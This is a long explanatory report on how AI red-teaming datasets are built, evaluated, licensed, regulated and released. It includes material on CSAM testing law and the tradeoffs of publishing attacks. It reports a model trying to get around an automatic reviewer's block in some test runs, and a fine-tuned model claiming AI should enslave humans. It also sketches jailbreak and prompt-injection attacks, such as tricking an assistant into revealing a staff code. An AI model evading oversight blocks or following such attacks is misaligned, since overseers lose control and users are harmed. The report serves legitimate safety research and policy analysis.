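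The forecast comes from what OpenAI calls deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of past conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data.
2. Remove the last reply from each one and have the new model write its own.
3. Label the new replies automatically for disallowed content.
4. Do the same with GPT-5.5 and compare the two models' rates.

The forecast and the results on the hard items can conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly better than GPT-5.5 on the hard items about sexual content (94.8% against 94.4%), but the simulation predicted that violations would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns. The difference on the hard items is small enough to be noise. The predicted rise passed OpenAI's test of statistical significance, but OpenAI used a lenient threshold and did not correct for testing many categories, so one or two false positives would be unsurprising.

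OpenAI checked the method by comparing a simulation of GPT-5.5 with the model's actual behaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.2, so a true rate of 0.05% might come out as 0.06%. Errors tended to be larger for rarer problems. False alarms from the automatic labeller can also inflate low rates, although comparing two simulations removes much of this error if the labeller treats both models alike.

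Deployment simulation deals with several causes of misleading scores because it uses recent, private conversations from real use. But the sample leaves out users who have opted out and conversations with images, and it can't show how people will behave once they have used the new model. For example, someone who gives up after failing to get help from GPT-5.5 may try again with GPT-5.6.

Few others could copy the method. A tester needs roughly 185,000 conversations for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% at OpenAI's threshold. The shop, with perhaps a few hundred calls a week, would do better to test difficult cases and accept that the result is not an error rate.

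### Anthropic's revised suites

Anthropic has also revised its tests as models and threats have changed. For Claude Sonnet 5, it updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new forms of misuse. For Opus 5, it added a multi-turn suite on election integrity and also ran the earlier Opus 4.8 on it, which gave readers their only baseline for the new scores. Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8.

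Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on multi-turn tests overall, but in conversations about harm reduction, such as safer drug use, its answers were often longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. A pass-or-fail score might not show this kind of change.

Single-turn tests are still useful. In September, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, though it performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. A tester who had dropped single-turn tests as too easy would have missed this difference.

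Scores usually rise when test data contaminates training or models learn a test's style. A high score on an old test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, but a falling score is fairly strong evidence that something has got worse. Saturated tests are still worth running to detect regressions, even after they stop being useful for ranking models.

### Scale's retired leaderboard

Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* describes a public ranking that used 1,000 prompts written by ten full-time red teamers, who were chosen after three rounds of interviews. They came from fields including chemistry, special education and advertising, and worked together on site. Getting prompts this way cost far more than paying crowdworkers by the conversation.

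Scale took care not to favour any model. The red teamers wrote 91.5% of the prompts without a particular model in mind, and practised on three commercial models that were not in the ranking. A colleague who had seen none of the models' responses then chose which prompts to use. The leaderboard largely avoided the bias of building a test from one model's failures. But the team had trained mostly on Llama 2, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and Scale acknowledged that this could help or hurt those models. The red teamers knew their weaknesses, but the developers might have trained on earlier attacks.

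Careful human writing improved the test, but Scale still marked the leaderboard as deprecated as of January 2025. Saturation is a plausible reason, but a change in the company's priorities would look the same from outside. The team had experience with longer attacks but kept the prompts single-turn "for the sake of evaluation simplicity", so the format would have become dated even if the prompts had stayed difficult.

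### The case for fixed tests and the case for renewed ones

Anyone can check a fixed public test. Souly and colleagues could count the bomb-making requests in AdvBench because the whole list is public. In a private dataset, the same fault might go unnoticed. Fixed tests also let researchers compare two defences on identical items, even in experiments run years apart.

Supporters of private tests can reply that an exact comparison is worth little if one of the models has trained on the test items. This is a serious problem for commercial models, whose training data outsiders can't inspect. It matters less in a laboratory experiment, where the researchers train both models and know what data they used.

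The case for renewed or private tests is that a model cannot have learned items that were written after its training or kept private until then. Secrecy also keeps the most dangerous prompts out of circulation. Defences that pass fixed test sets have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapt to those defences. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards, had not become materially weaker against the historical jailbreaks the company retested, but the company still found new techniques that worked.

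Updating datasets makes it harder to track progress over time. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores from different system cards in general, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Even small revisions can affect scores. In September, OpenAI slightly updated its tests of whether models respect restrictions. In one of them, an automatic reviewer has just blocked the model's action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block 5% of the time before the update and 7.3% after it, though some of the increase may be chance. OpenAI also reran GPT-6 Astra on the updated tests, so readers can still compare the two models.

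Outsiders can't check the results of a private test without the dataset. Most of the model releases with safety results that Röttger and colleagues examined relied on undisclosed data. A developer that writes, runs and marks its own test could change it in a way that happens to suit its latest model, and nobody else could tell. Private tests are therefore better for deciding whether to release a model than for convincing others that the decision was right.

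### Hidden portions, scheduled renewal and outside custodians

Several arrangements are meant to combine the strengths of public and private datasets. The simplest is to write one set of items, split it at random and publish half. Because the split is random, a model that has not seen the public items should score about the same on both halves.

Suppose the shop publishes 500 of its test calls and hides another 500, and a new assistant handles 98% of the public calls and 90% of the hidden ones. The standard error of the difference is

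√(0.98 × 0.02/500 + 0.90 × 0.10/500) ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points. The gap of 8 points is more than five times as large, so the assistant has almost certainly learned the public calls. With only 50 calls in each half, the standard error would be 4.7 points, and the same gap could be chance. A hidden portion therefore needs hundreds of independent items. It also can't reveal a model that has learned the style of the test or recognises it, because both halves have the same style.

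A hidden test set becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody reads it. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 90% on such items, and announces the best result. With 500 hidden items, each score varies by about 1.3 points by chance, and the highest of the 20 will be around 92.5% on average. Limiting submissions keeps this effect small. Keeping the items secret is harder, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's servers. The organisers then depend on the developer's promise not to keep them.

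Scheduled renewal replaces test items before they lose their value. The organisers can compare results across editions by running the same old model on both. If it scores 90% on the 2026 edition and 84% on the 2027 edition, the new items appear to be 6 points harder. A new model that scores 88% in 2027 is then about 4 points better than the old one, even though its score is lower than the old model's 2026 score. But if the old model had learned some of the 2026 items, part of the 6-point gap is due to contamination, and adding 6 points to the new model's score to compare it with 2026 results would overstate its performance. The organisers can avoid this by choosing a model whose training ended before the 2026 edition came out. An open-weight model that anyone can keep is a safer choice, because developers withdraw old models from service.

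Gray Swan's contests are nearly a case of an outside body renewing a test on a schedule. OpenAI reports results on 1,810 attacks selected from contests in the first two quarters of 2026. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's own test of indirect prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, attackers would succeed within 15 attempts about 3.1% of the time (1 − 0.9979^15). Repeated attempts therefore explain only part of the difference between the two tests. The contest attacks were probably also harder for the model, and they left more room to measure improvement than OpenAI's own test did.

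An outside custodian can also set a standard that does not depend on the latest model. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* covers hazards such as violent crime, suicide and defamation, and gives its top grade, "Excellent", only to systems that produce violating responses less than 0.1% of the time. By the 3/*n* rule, a system would have to pass about 3,000 independent prompts without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. The judge would also have to flag almost no safe responses by mistake.

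Custodians need money to write new items, and the obvious source is the companies whose models they test. Gray Swan, for example, sells private evaluations to developers whose models it ranks. Government institutes do not depend on those sales. The British and American institutes already hold the full set of successful attacks from Gray Swan's indirect-injection contest, so they could run those attacks on new models without publishing the prompts.

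## Licences, contracts and criminal law

Some red-teaming data stay private because the people who hold them have no right to publish them. A dataset maker may need separate permissions to provoke the model, to keep the result and to share it. The table shows how these permissions differ for the online shop, assuming its telephone assistant runs on a model rented from an AI company.

| Permission | What the shop wants to do | What could prevent it |
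|---|---|---|
| To provoke the model | Have testers trick the assistant into revealing the staff code | The AI company's terms of service |
| To hold the result | Keep recordings of test calls and real frauds | Privacy law, because real callers can be identified |
| To share it | Publish the recordings for other retailers | Privacy law, the AI company's terms, and the rights of anyone whose words are in the recordings |

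For a few kinds of material, above all sexual images of children, criminal law can rule out all three.

### What dataset licences allow

Licences deal mainly with sharing. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 144 open datasets and found that most have permissive licences. The MIT licence, which allows almost any use as long as the licence text stays attached, covers 58 datasets (40.3%). Versions of the Creative Commons CC BY 4.0 licence, which requires users to give credit and say what they changed, cover 43 (29.9%). Another 23 (16.0%) use Apache 2.0, which adds protection against patent claims. Fifteen datasets (10.4%) prohibit commercial use, two have more restrictive custom terms, and 15 (10.4%) state no licence.

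The 15 non-commercial datasets must be among the 43 under Creative Commons, because the total would otherwise exceed 144. That leaves 109 datasets (76%) whose licences allow commercial use, so licences alone explain little of the shortage. The restrictions mostly affect companies, which also train and sell chatbots. A university can test a model with a non-commercial dataset, but a company that trains a paid product on it probably breaches the licence.

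A missing licence can be as restrictive as a strict one. Copyright normally applies by default, so people may be able to download a file without having the right to copy it into a product. A cautious company would have to write to the creators of those 15 datasets for permission, and some of them may have changed jobs.

### What a licence cannot grant

Publishers can license only the rights they hold, and many datasets contain data from older ones. QHarm, for example, comes entirely from AnthropicHarmlessBase, which Anthropic released in 2022. If Anthropic's licence had forbidden commercial use, a more generous licence on QHarm would not have removed the restriction. Users therefore have to read the licence of a dataset and the licences of all the datasets it was built from.

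The chain is longer for WildJailbreak, the training set from *WildTeaming at Scale*. The table follows a single jailbreak through it.

| Step | What happens | Legal question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Somebody writes a jailbreak and posts it online | Has the writer allowed others to reuse it? |
| 2 | A user pastes it into WildChat's free chatbot and agrees to the recording | Can the user give permission for the writer's words? |
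| 3 | Researchers publish the WildChat logs | Does their licence cover the pasted text? |
| 4 | Another team has GPT-4 extract the tactics from the prompt | Do OpenAI's terms limit the use of GPT-4's output? |
| 5 | The team applies the tactics to new requests and publishes WildJailbreak | Which of the earlier limits still apply? |

The user in step 2 can't license a text that belongs to someone else, so the licence in step 3 may not cover it. The problem is smaller by step 5, because copyright protects a text's wording, not its ideas. A new prompt that uses the same tactic in different words probably doesn't need the original writer's permission. A dataset that copies the jailbreak word for word is harder to defend, especially if the jailbreak is a long and inventive story. Plain requests such as "Tell me the staff discount code" are probably too short and ordinary for copyright to protect.

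Using GPT-4 in step 4 raises a contract question, because AI companies commonly forbid customers to use a model's output to develop competing models. A contract binds only those who agree to it, so the restriction applies to the team that used GPT-4 but may not apply to someone else who downloads the finished dataset. However, that person may well have accepted the same terms through their own account with the company.

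Such a restriction affects training data most, and these are already scarcer than testing data. Testing a chatbot with prompts that GPT-4 wrote does not create a competitor to GPT-4, but fine-tuning a chatbot on GPT-4's answers might. Training a filter that only screens messages falls somewhere in between. A developer can avoid the restriction by generating data with a model whose licence places no limits on output, but the best open-weight models are less capable than the strongest commercial ones.

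In the United States, copyright requires a human author, so the publisher of a fully synthetic dataset may have no copyright in prompts that a model wrote by itself. The publisher could then find it hard to enforce a "non-commercial" restriction against someone who never agreed to it.

### Personal data in conversation logs

The most realistic data come from real conversations, which also contain the most personal information. WildChat's users agreed to have their chats collected, and the people in ShareGPT chose to share theirs. OpenAI's simulations of new models use conversations only from users who allow it. But permission to use a conversation inside a company does not extend to publishing it, and a user who accepts a notice to use a free chatbot may not expect strangers to read the conversation years later.

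Consent also covers only the person who gives it. Somebody who asks a chatbot how to answer a cruel message from a sister may paste in the message, her name and details of her illness without her consent. Many attacks also involve other people, since stalking, harassment and fraud all need a target, and some of the targets in the logs will be real.

Publishers can remove names, telephone numbers and email addresses automatically, but software has more trouble finding descriptions that identify someone, such as "the only midwife in the village". Replacing each user's name with a code still leaves a risk if the code links all of that user's chats, because an employer mentioned in one, a street in another and a diagnosis in a third could together identify the person. European data protection law generally treats information as personal for as long as someone could reasonably connect it to an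 individual, and it has stricter rules for health information. It also lets people withdraw their consent, but this has little practical effect once thousands of others have downloaded the file.

Privacy conflicts most directly with usefulness in data on vulnerable users. A good test record for the 900-calorie diet request would include the person's eating disorder, age and earlier messages, all of which a careful publisher would remove. Personal details also make the 863 LMSYS conversations flagged for self-harm both valuable for testing and sensitive.

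Fraud calls are easier to deal with. The shop's staff could retell each call with invented names and addresses, and the retold version would still contain the trick. A paraphrase of a distressed person's conversation, however, may lose the exact words a model needs to recognise. For such conversations, it may be safer to run the tests where the data are already held and publish only the results.

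### Contracts that forbid the test

A company's usage policy sets out what people may do with its models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that these policies generally prohibit inputs that elicit undesirable outputs, including many that are legal. Red teaming consists of writing such inputs, so a test can break the policy even if the tester reports every result to the company. Breaking the policy also breaks the terms of service, and the company can respond by closing the tester's account or suing.

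Longpre and colleagues report that AI companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, justification or an opportunity to appeal. Losing an account can also end a researcher's other projects that depend on the same model. AI companies have more control over researchers' access than social media companies do, because most prominent models require an account and outsiders can't see what a model tells other people.

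Fear of suspension can affect which data researchers produce. According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers may choose milder attacks over dangerous ones, or text over images. Some share their findings only with close contacts because they don't know what they may publish. Companies run access programmes for researchers, but there is a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helps an application.

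These observations come from informal discussions among the 23 authors and their colleagues, so they describe how the terms could discourage research but don't measure how often this happens. The paper lists many attacks that outside researchers published anyway, several by its own authors. The terms may still have pushed some of this work towards open-weight models, which researchers can run without an account. Attacks that work on weak open models often fail on the leading commercial ones.

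### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies to make two voluntary commitments:

1. A legal safe harbour: the company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities.
2. A technical safe harbour: the company does not suspend or restrict an account because of such research.

Researchers need both protections, because one who is safe from a lawsuit can still lose access halfway through an experiment, and keeping an account open does not stop the company from threatening legal action. The proposal extends a definition of "good faith" that the US Department of Justice applied to computer security in 2022, under which the tester works in a way designed to avoid harm and uses the findings mainly to improve safety.

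One objection to a safe harbour is that attackers would claim to be researchers. The two may send identical prompts, so a company can't tell them apart by reading their messages. A safe harbour could give an impostor more attempts, though it would not make the model more likely to answer any given prompt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, an attacker whose account is closed after five attempts has about a 5% chance of success, compared with 63% for one who gets 100.

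Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to limit this. A company could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which researchers get protected accounts, so an impostor would have to deceive an institution that knows its own staff. Or it could keep suspending accounts as usual but offer a transparent appeal to people suspended because of their research. An appeal gives an impostor almost nothing, because the account stays closed until somebody reviews the evidence, but it also helps honest researchers less, because they lose time while they wait. Having institutions vouch for researchers works better for long experiments but leaves out people without an institution, unless a nonprofit will vouch for them.

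Neither method fully answers the objection, because a university can misjudge a person. But the alternative also has a drawback, because attackers ignore the terms of service. Prohibiting prompts that both attackers and researchers use therefore mainly deters careful researchers, who would have reported what they found.

In 2026, much outside testing is by invitation. AI companies sponsor contests such as Gray Swan's and give selected experts access before a release. Contest entrants need no safe harbour for the attacks they are asked to make. But the organisers choose the models, tasks and languages, and control most of the results. Someone who wants to test how a chatbot answers Hausa speakers' questions about self-harm would have to wait for a company to sponsor a contest on that subject, or work under the terms of an ordinary account. The commitments that Longpre and colleagues propose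 would protect independent projects like this.

### When the test creates illegal material

A company can exempt testers from its terms of service, but not from criminal law. Testing for most harms is not a crime. Asking a chatbot how to commit fraud, for example, is not itself fraud. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest exception. A tester who gets an image generator to produce it has made and possesses an illegal image, and commits a further offence by sending it to a colleague.

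A 1994 amendment extended a 1978 British law on child sexual abuse images to "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that appear to be photographs, according to Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The law applies whether or not a real child was involved. Cartoon-like images come under a separate 2009 law, and lawyers are unsure which law applies to images that are highly realistic but still recognisably artificial.

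In Germany, too, making, possessing and distributing such images are all crimes. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues worked through a set of hypothetical cases with two public prosecutors and two legal scholars in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). They conclude that the main offender is generally the user who deliberately generates the image. The developer, researcher or company representative responsible for the model may also be liable for assisting, depending on factors such as how well the system filters illegal content and whether it helps users to share images. German criminal law punishes only individuals, so the company itself could not be held criminally liable.

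No court has ruled on these cases, which assume that the user wants the images. But a tester also asks for illegal images deliberately, and would need a legal exception to avoid being treated the same way. Researchers who publish a model also have a reason to want good tests, because effective filtering may reduce their liability. Developers therefore have a legal incentive to build strong safeguards, but take a legal risk if they test them directly.

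Developers have had to use indirect methods. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children, suggests assuming that a model that can produce images of both children and nude adults can also combine the two. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that an international research team is studying the limits of this idea with harmless images. After the team removed about 94% of a model's training data for a concept such as children, the model could still produce a child wearing glasses. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that cleaning the training data may not be enough.

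Thorn's rule is a sensible precaution, but it is little help in judging safeguards. Many general-purpose image generators would fail it, including some whose filters block every illegal request. Somebody has to try to get past the filters to find out whether they work.

### The UK's technology testing defence

The UK has passed a law to allow such tests. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the UK government acknowledged that existing law either blocked companies from testing whether an AI system could produce this material or exposed them to serious legal risk if they did, so developers could not tell when their safeguards failed. The bill already contained a narrower power to authorise tests of image generators built to produce child abuse images. The government replaced it with a power that also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

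The result is section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It works in several stages:

1. The Secretary of State, a senior government minister, drafts regulations that create a defence to certain offences.
2. Both houses of Parliament approve the draft.
3. The Secretary of State authorises particular people or organisations to carry out tests, and may attach conditions and charge fees to recover costs.
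4. An authorised tester who is accused of one of the listed offences can rely on the defence.

The tests must be meant to investigate whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or to find out whether the technology can be used that way. The second purpose covers ordinary chatbots and image generators, which nobody designed for abuse. The regulations may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

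Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only lets the minister make regulations. Ministers do not appear to have published any by early December. Without regulations there is no testing defence, so a British company that generated an illegal image in a test today would have no more protection under section 111 than it had before the Act.

The Act does not specify what kinds of organisation may become testers. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and gets them removed. The memorandum adds that the minister could authorise officials in government departments. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the AI Security Institute expects only a small number of organisations to be authorised, under strict conditions.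 A university laboratory could apply, but section 111 does not entitle it to authorisation, and Parliament does not vote on individual decisions. A safe harbour would be much broader, because it would protect anyone who followed published rules.

Limiting testing to a small group has advantages when the material is this serious. The government can inspect a few organisations closely, and an abuser can't gain immunity by claiming to be a researcher. But the tests will reflect the ideas of the few people allowed to run them.

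### Which offences the defence could cover

The offences listed in section 112 include making, possessing and distributing indecent images of children, creating fake intimate images of adults, and possessing extreme pornography. Some of the listed offences could apply to written material, such as possessing a "paedophile manual", meaning advice on abusing children. The Act extends this offence to advice on creating abuse images, though that change was not in force in August 2026. Once it is in force, a dataset with notes on which prompts get past an image generator's safeguards might count as advice, even if it contained no images.

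Another new offence, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison, concerns "image-generators", which are things made or adapted for creating abuse images. "Thing" includes "information in electronic form", which might cover a collection of prompts written to draw such images out of a model. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. A tester could try to use the Act's defence for people who can prove that they acted to prevent or investigate crime. This offence was not in force in August either, but anyone who keeps adversarial prompts on the subject has reason to watch for its start date.

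Section 112's list of offences has gaps. PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes new pornography offences that took effect on 6 November 2026 and can apply to realistic AI images. They cover strangulation, sex between relatives, and sexual activity involving someone who is or pretends to be under 16. Only the strangulation offence is on the list. An authorised tester whose model produced one of the other kinds of image would have to rely on the new offences' general defence, which requires proving a "legitimate reason" for having the image. The minister can add offences to the list with Parliament's approval.

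Even a complete list would not produce a public dataset. The defence could protect people who make and keep the images during testing, but publishing them would hardly count as testing. The AI Security Institute intends the conditions to prevent sensitive content from leaking. Other developers would benefit from better safeguards and perhaps from published scores, but the prompts and images would stay with the authorised testers.

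The AI Security Institute points out that developers' checks on a model before release cannot fully prevent misuse, because offenders can later modify an open-weight model on their own computers. The defence should help most with products such as commercial image generators, whose makers can change the safeguards after a failed test.

### The position in the United States

American law is less clear about what is illegal. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, explains that the First Amendment protects some but not all AI-generated abuse material. It does not protect faked pornographic images of teenage girls, for example. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, contrasts a US ruling with Britain's stricter position. The American exceptions are of little help to testers, who can't know before they run a prompt whether the resulting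 image will be legal.

No US federal law protected people who test models for child sexual abuse material when Mithani examined the question in September 2025. Arkansas had included an exception for adversarial testing in its law, but a state can't protect anyone from federal prosecution. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports of such material, was the only group with federal authorisation to handle it. Thorn's engineers were not allowed to examine it, so when one of their models performed badly, they had to wait for comments from partners who were, which slowed the work. The engineers also avoided some red teaming because they did not know which parts were legal.

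Civitai, Meta and Microsoft nevertheless committed in 2024 to follow Thorn's safety principles, which include red teaming for abuse images. Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts test for child sexual exploitation material. Few companies describe their methods publicly, possibly because they fear prosecution. Outsiders therefore can't judge how thorough the tests are, and companies can't learn from each other's mistakes.

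Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour. She also considered weaker options. The Department of Justice could publish a "comfort letter" saying that it will not prosecute such tests, as it did for good-faith security research in 2022, or a president could issue an executive order. Either would be quicker than a law, but a later administration could withdraw it, and a company deciding whether to create illegal images needs to know that it will still be safe from prosecution several years later. Private agreements between the department and individual companies would be hard to extend to a whole industry.

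Abusers might pose as testers here too, so Pfefferkorn proposes limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. This is stricter than vouching by universities, and it would exclude the independent researchers whom Longpre and colleagues want to protect. The stricter rule is reasonable because an impostor with immunity for abuse images could make and keep them legally, whereas one with a protected chatbot account gets some extra attempts at a jailbreak. But if only companies may run the tests, the public again has to rely on what they choose to report.

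The debate became more urgent in January 2026, after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of people without their consent. In a New York Times article, Pfefferkorn called for immediate hearings. According to Newser, she compared the situation to the years before the government protected security researchers in 2022, which it did only after major Russian hacks. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports the change in law but doubts that xAI is much interested in making its model safer. A safe harbour helps companies that already want to test by removing a reason not to, but it would not affect companies that don't want to test unless Congress also required testing.

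Congress has also considered several related bills, but the protections in them are for other activities:

- The PROACTIV AI Data Act would limit the liability of AI companies that accidentally collect abuse images while gathering training data. Senator Cornyn, who supports it, says that companies would have to follow new federal guidance on screening the data.
- The Safe Cloud Storage Act would protect approved companies that store such images for the police. BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) records that the bill passed from the Senate to the House in May 2026.
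- The ENFORCE Act would apply the same penalties to AI-generated material as to other abuse material. The Senate passed it unanimously, according to Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Blumenthal, Lee, Kennedy Bill to Prosecute AI-Generated CSAM Passes Senate Unanimously* (2025).

The first two bills would allow certain companies to hold illegal images that they did not make. Neither would let a tester prompt a model to generate one, and the ENFORCE Act could increase the penalty for trying. The bills are still evidence that lawmakers will write exceptions for people who handle this material for a good reason, though Pfefferkorn sees some resistance in Congress to anything that looks like a favour to large technology companies.

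The *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a July 2026 bill introduced by Senator Mark Warner, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI that generates child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill (2026) lists benchmarks and testing by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, regular reviews by agencies, and a process for suppliers to correct faults, but no defence for testers. The bill went to a Senate committee on 21 July. If it became law without such a defence, suppliers would have a strong commercial reason to find out whether their models can produce illegal images, but would still risk prosecution for testing this directly.

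## Risks to the public and to the people who make the data

Even when the law lets a team publish its red-teaming data, the team has to consider both whether publication would help attackers more than defenders and how the work affects the people who write and judge the material. Keeping a dataset private may protect the public, but it doesn't help a tester who has already spent a month writing abusive text.

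### Which parts of a record are dangerous

A fraudster would learn nothing new from the request in the shop's record ("Tell me the staff discount code"). The story about the new cashier is more useful to them, because it may also work on other shops' assistants. The reply contains the code, but the shop can make the reply worthless by changing the code.

| Part of the record | What an attacker gains | What ends the danger |
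|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Usually no more than an idea of what to ask | Usually there is no danger to end |
| Wording that succeeded | A way past the safeguards of one or more models | Fixing every model it works on |
| Model's answer | The help itself, if the answer is correct | A new code or a software patch, but nothing for correct instructions for a weapon |

Requests from specialists can be an exception. If an expert asks about an obscure step in making a pathogen, the question itself reveals that the step matters.

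Publishers can release the prompts in a red-teaming dataset without the models' answers. Someone testing a new model can work without the answers, but their absence hinders anyone training an output filter or checking a judge's verdicts. Leaving them out also gives little protection if readers can easily regenerate them. When a dataset includes the successful wording and names an open-weight model, anyone can run the prompt on that model and get a similar answer, and the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

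### The argument for withholding data

The case against publication rests on three premises:

1. The data would help attackers.
2. Attackers could not easily get the same help elsewhere.
3. Defenders can manage without publication.

One objection to the claim that the data would help attackers is that many records are useless to them. Large collections contain thousands of near-copies, attacks that work on weak models often fail on strong ones, and a model's frightening answer may be wrong. The size of a dataset is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

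Attackers also have other sources, such as the jailbreaks that WildChat's users found online and pasted in. Feffer and colleagues, who simulated attacks, similarly argue that their paper adds little to what an attacker could do, because the attack algorithm and the original instructions were already public. But an attacker who downloads a collection already sorted by success skips the work of generating and judging the attacks, and Feffer and colleagues did not release their simulated attacks.

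A large AI company can use its own data if nothing is published, but a small team testing a chatbot in Hausa may have only what others publish. In child safety, the law prevents most data sharing, and this hinders defenders. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, report that no standard evaluation datasets exist for AI-generated abuse images. Most organisations lack the offender data that an accurate classifier needs, and red teamers' prompts may not resemble what offenders write.

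Kale and colleagues also warn that openness about safeguards can help offenders find vulnerable models. Even a table of scores, which a business can use to choose the safest model, can help an attacker find the weakest.

How much these objections matter depends on the possible damage. The expected extra harm from publication is roughly

(attackers who use the data) × (increase in each one's chance of success) × (harm if one succeeds).

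A small increase in an attack's chance of success is tolerable when the result is a rude reply, but may not be when the result could be many deaths. The fact that a method was already public is therefore a weaker defence for publishing datasets of the more dangerous attacks.

### Insults, software attacks and weapons

The argument for withholding red-teaming data is weakest for insults and bias. People can write insults without a chatbot, and defenders need many examples because prejudice varies between countries and languages. Full publication is usually reasonable if publishers remove real people's names and warn readers about the content.

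**Software attacks.** A working attack on a program or an AI agent is dangerous until somebody fixes the weakness, and the people who fix it need the details. This favours sharing the details privately before publishing them, as in Mozilla's release of bounty findings. The delay has to give everyone affected enough time to fix the weakness. Some attacks in Gray Swan's indirect-injection contest worked on many models, so a fix by one company would have left the others exposed.

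The choice of which attacks to publish also determines who remains at risk. The contest's organisers published only attacks that had failed on every closed model. This protected the companies that make those models, but not any business still running the version of Qwen on which the attacks had worked.

**Biological and chemical weapons.** Patching a model can't make correct instructions for a weapon harmless. A model can select individual facts that may already be in libraries, put them in order and correct a beginner's mistakes. Anthropic assesses that Claude Fable 5.1 can already give meaningful help with known weapons, so even a small increase in an attacker's chances matters.

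A few developers and government institutes can test for these risks without a public dataset, but everyone else has to trust their results. The best compromise is probably to share the successful prompts and the models' answers only with those testers, and to publish which subjects the tests covered and how often each model failed. Outsiders could then still notice gaps, such as the seven classes of dangerous capability that Jin and colleagues' 200 queries did not cover.

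### Harmful transcripts as training data

Published answers can also cause harm by accident. A developer short of training data might fine-tune a chatbot on red-teaming transcripts without removing the harmful answers. The chatbot would learn to give such answers, and its behaviour could also get worse on subjects the transcripts don't cover.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. When they asked the model questions unrelated to programming, chosen to reveal misalignment, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to behave like an assistant that harms its users, since the examples are as consistent with that behavior as with only writing insecure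 code.

The effect disappeared when the users in the examples said they wanted insecure code for a security class, even though the code was the same. Models trained to comply with openly harmful requests also showed much less of it. Transcripts in which a tester asks for something harmful and gets it may therefore be less risky as training data than transcripts in which a chatbot misleads someone who trusts it, for example with false medical advice.

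A developer can reduce the risk by using harmful replies only to train filters or as examples of what to avoid, which requires each reply to keep its label as harmful or harmless. Filtering the data helps, but research in 2026 found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, so developers should also test the finished model on subjects unrelated to that data.

### Release practices

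Researchers and companies have settled on several compromises between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Practice | Example | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anthropic's 38,961 attacks from 2022, with the chatbot's replies | Almost nothing |
| Removal of answers | Feffer and colleagues' printed examples, which stop before the dangerous steps | The evidence that an answer was harmful |
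| Gated release | The same team's raw attacks and responses, available on request to researchers and affected developers | Time, and access if the team refuses |
| Sharing with developers and governments | The 2,679 attacks from Gray Swan's indirect-injection contest | All but 95 of the attacks |
| Summary statistics only | Tava's study of how attacker models lose variety | All the attacks and answers |

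Feffer and colleagues combined two of these practices. In one of their simulations, a request for instructions for making ricin, a poison, produced a story with real technical detail. They printed enough to show that the detail was there but left out the operative steps. They also promised not to release the full data to anyone until they had notified the developers of the five open-weight models they had attacked. Gating keeps out casual readers and gives the publisher a record of who has the data, but the publisher can't recall a file once somebody passes it on.

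Some teams also withhold the instructions they gave their testers or attacker models. Samvelyan and colleagues withheld theirs for Rainbow Teaming to prevent misuse. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found full instructions for some and none for others. They consider results uninterpretable without the instructions, since the wording can change the success rate.

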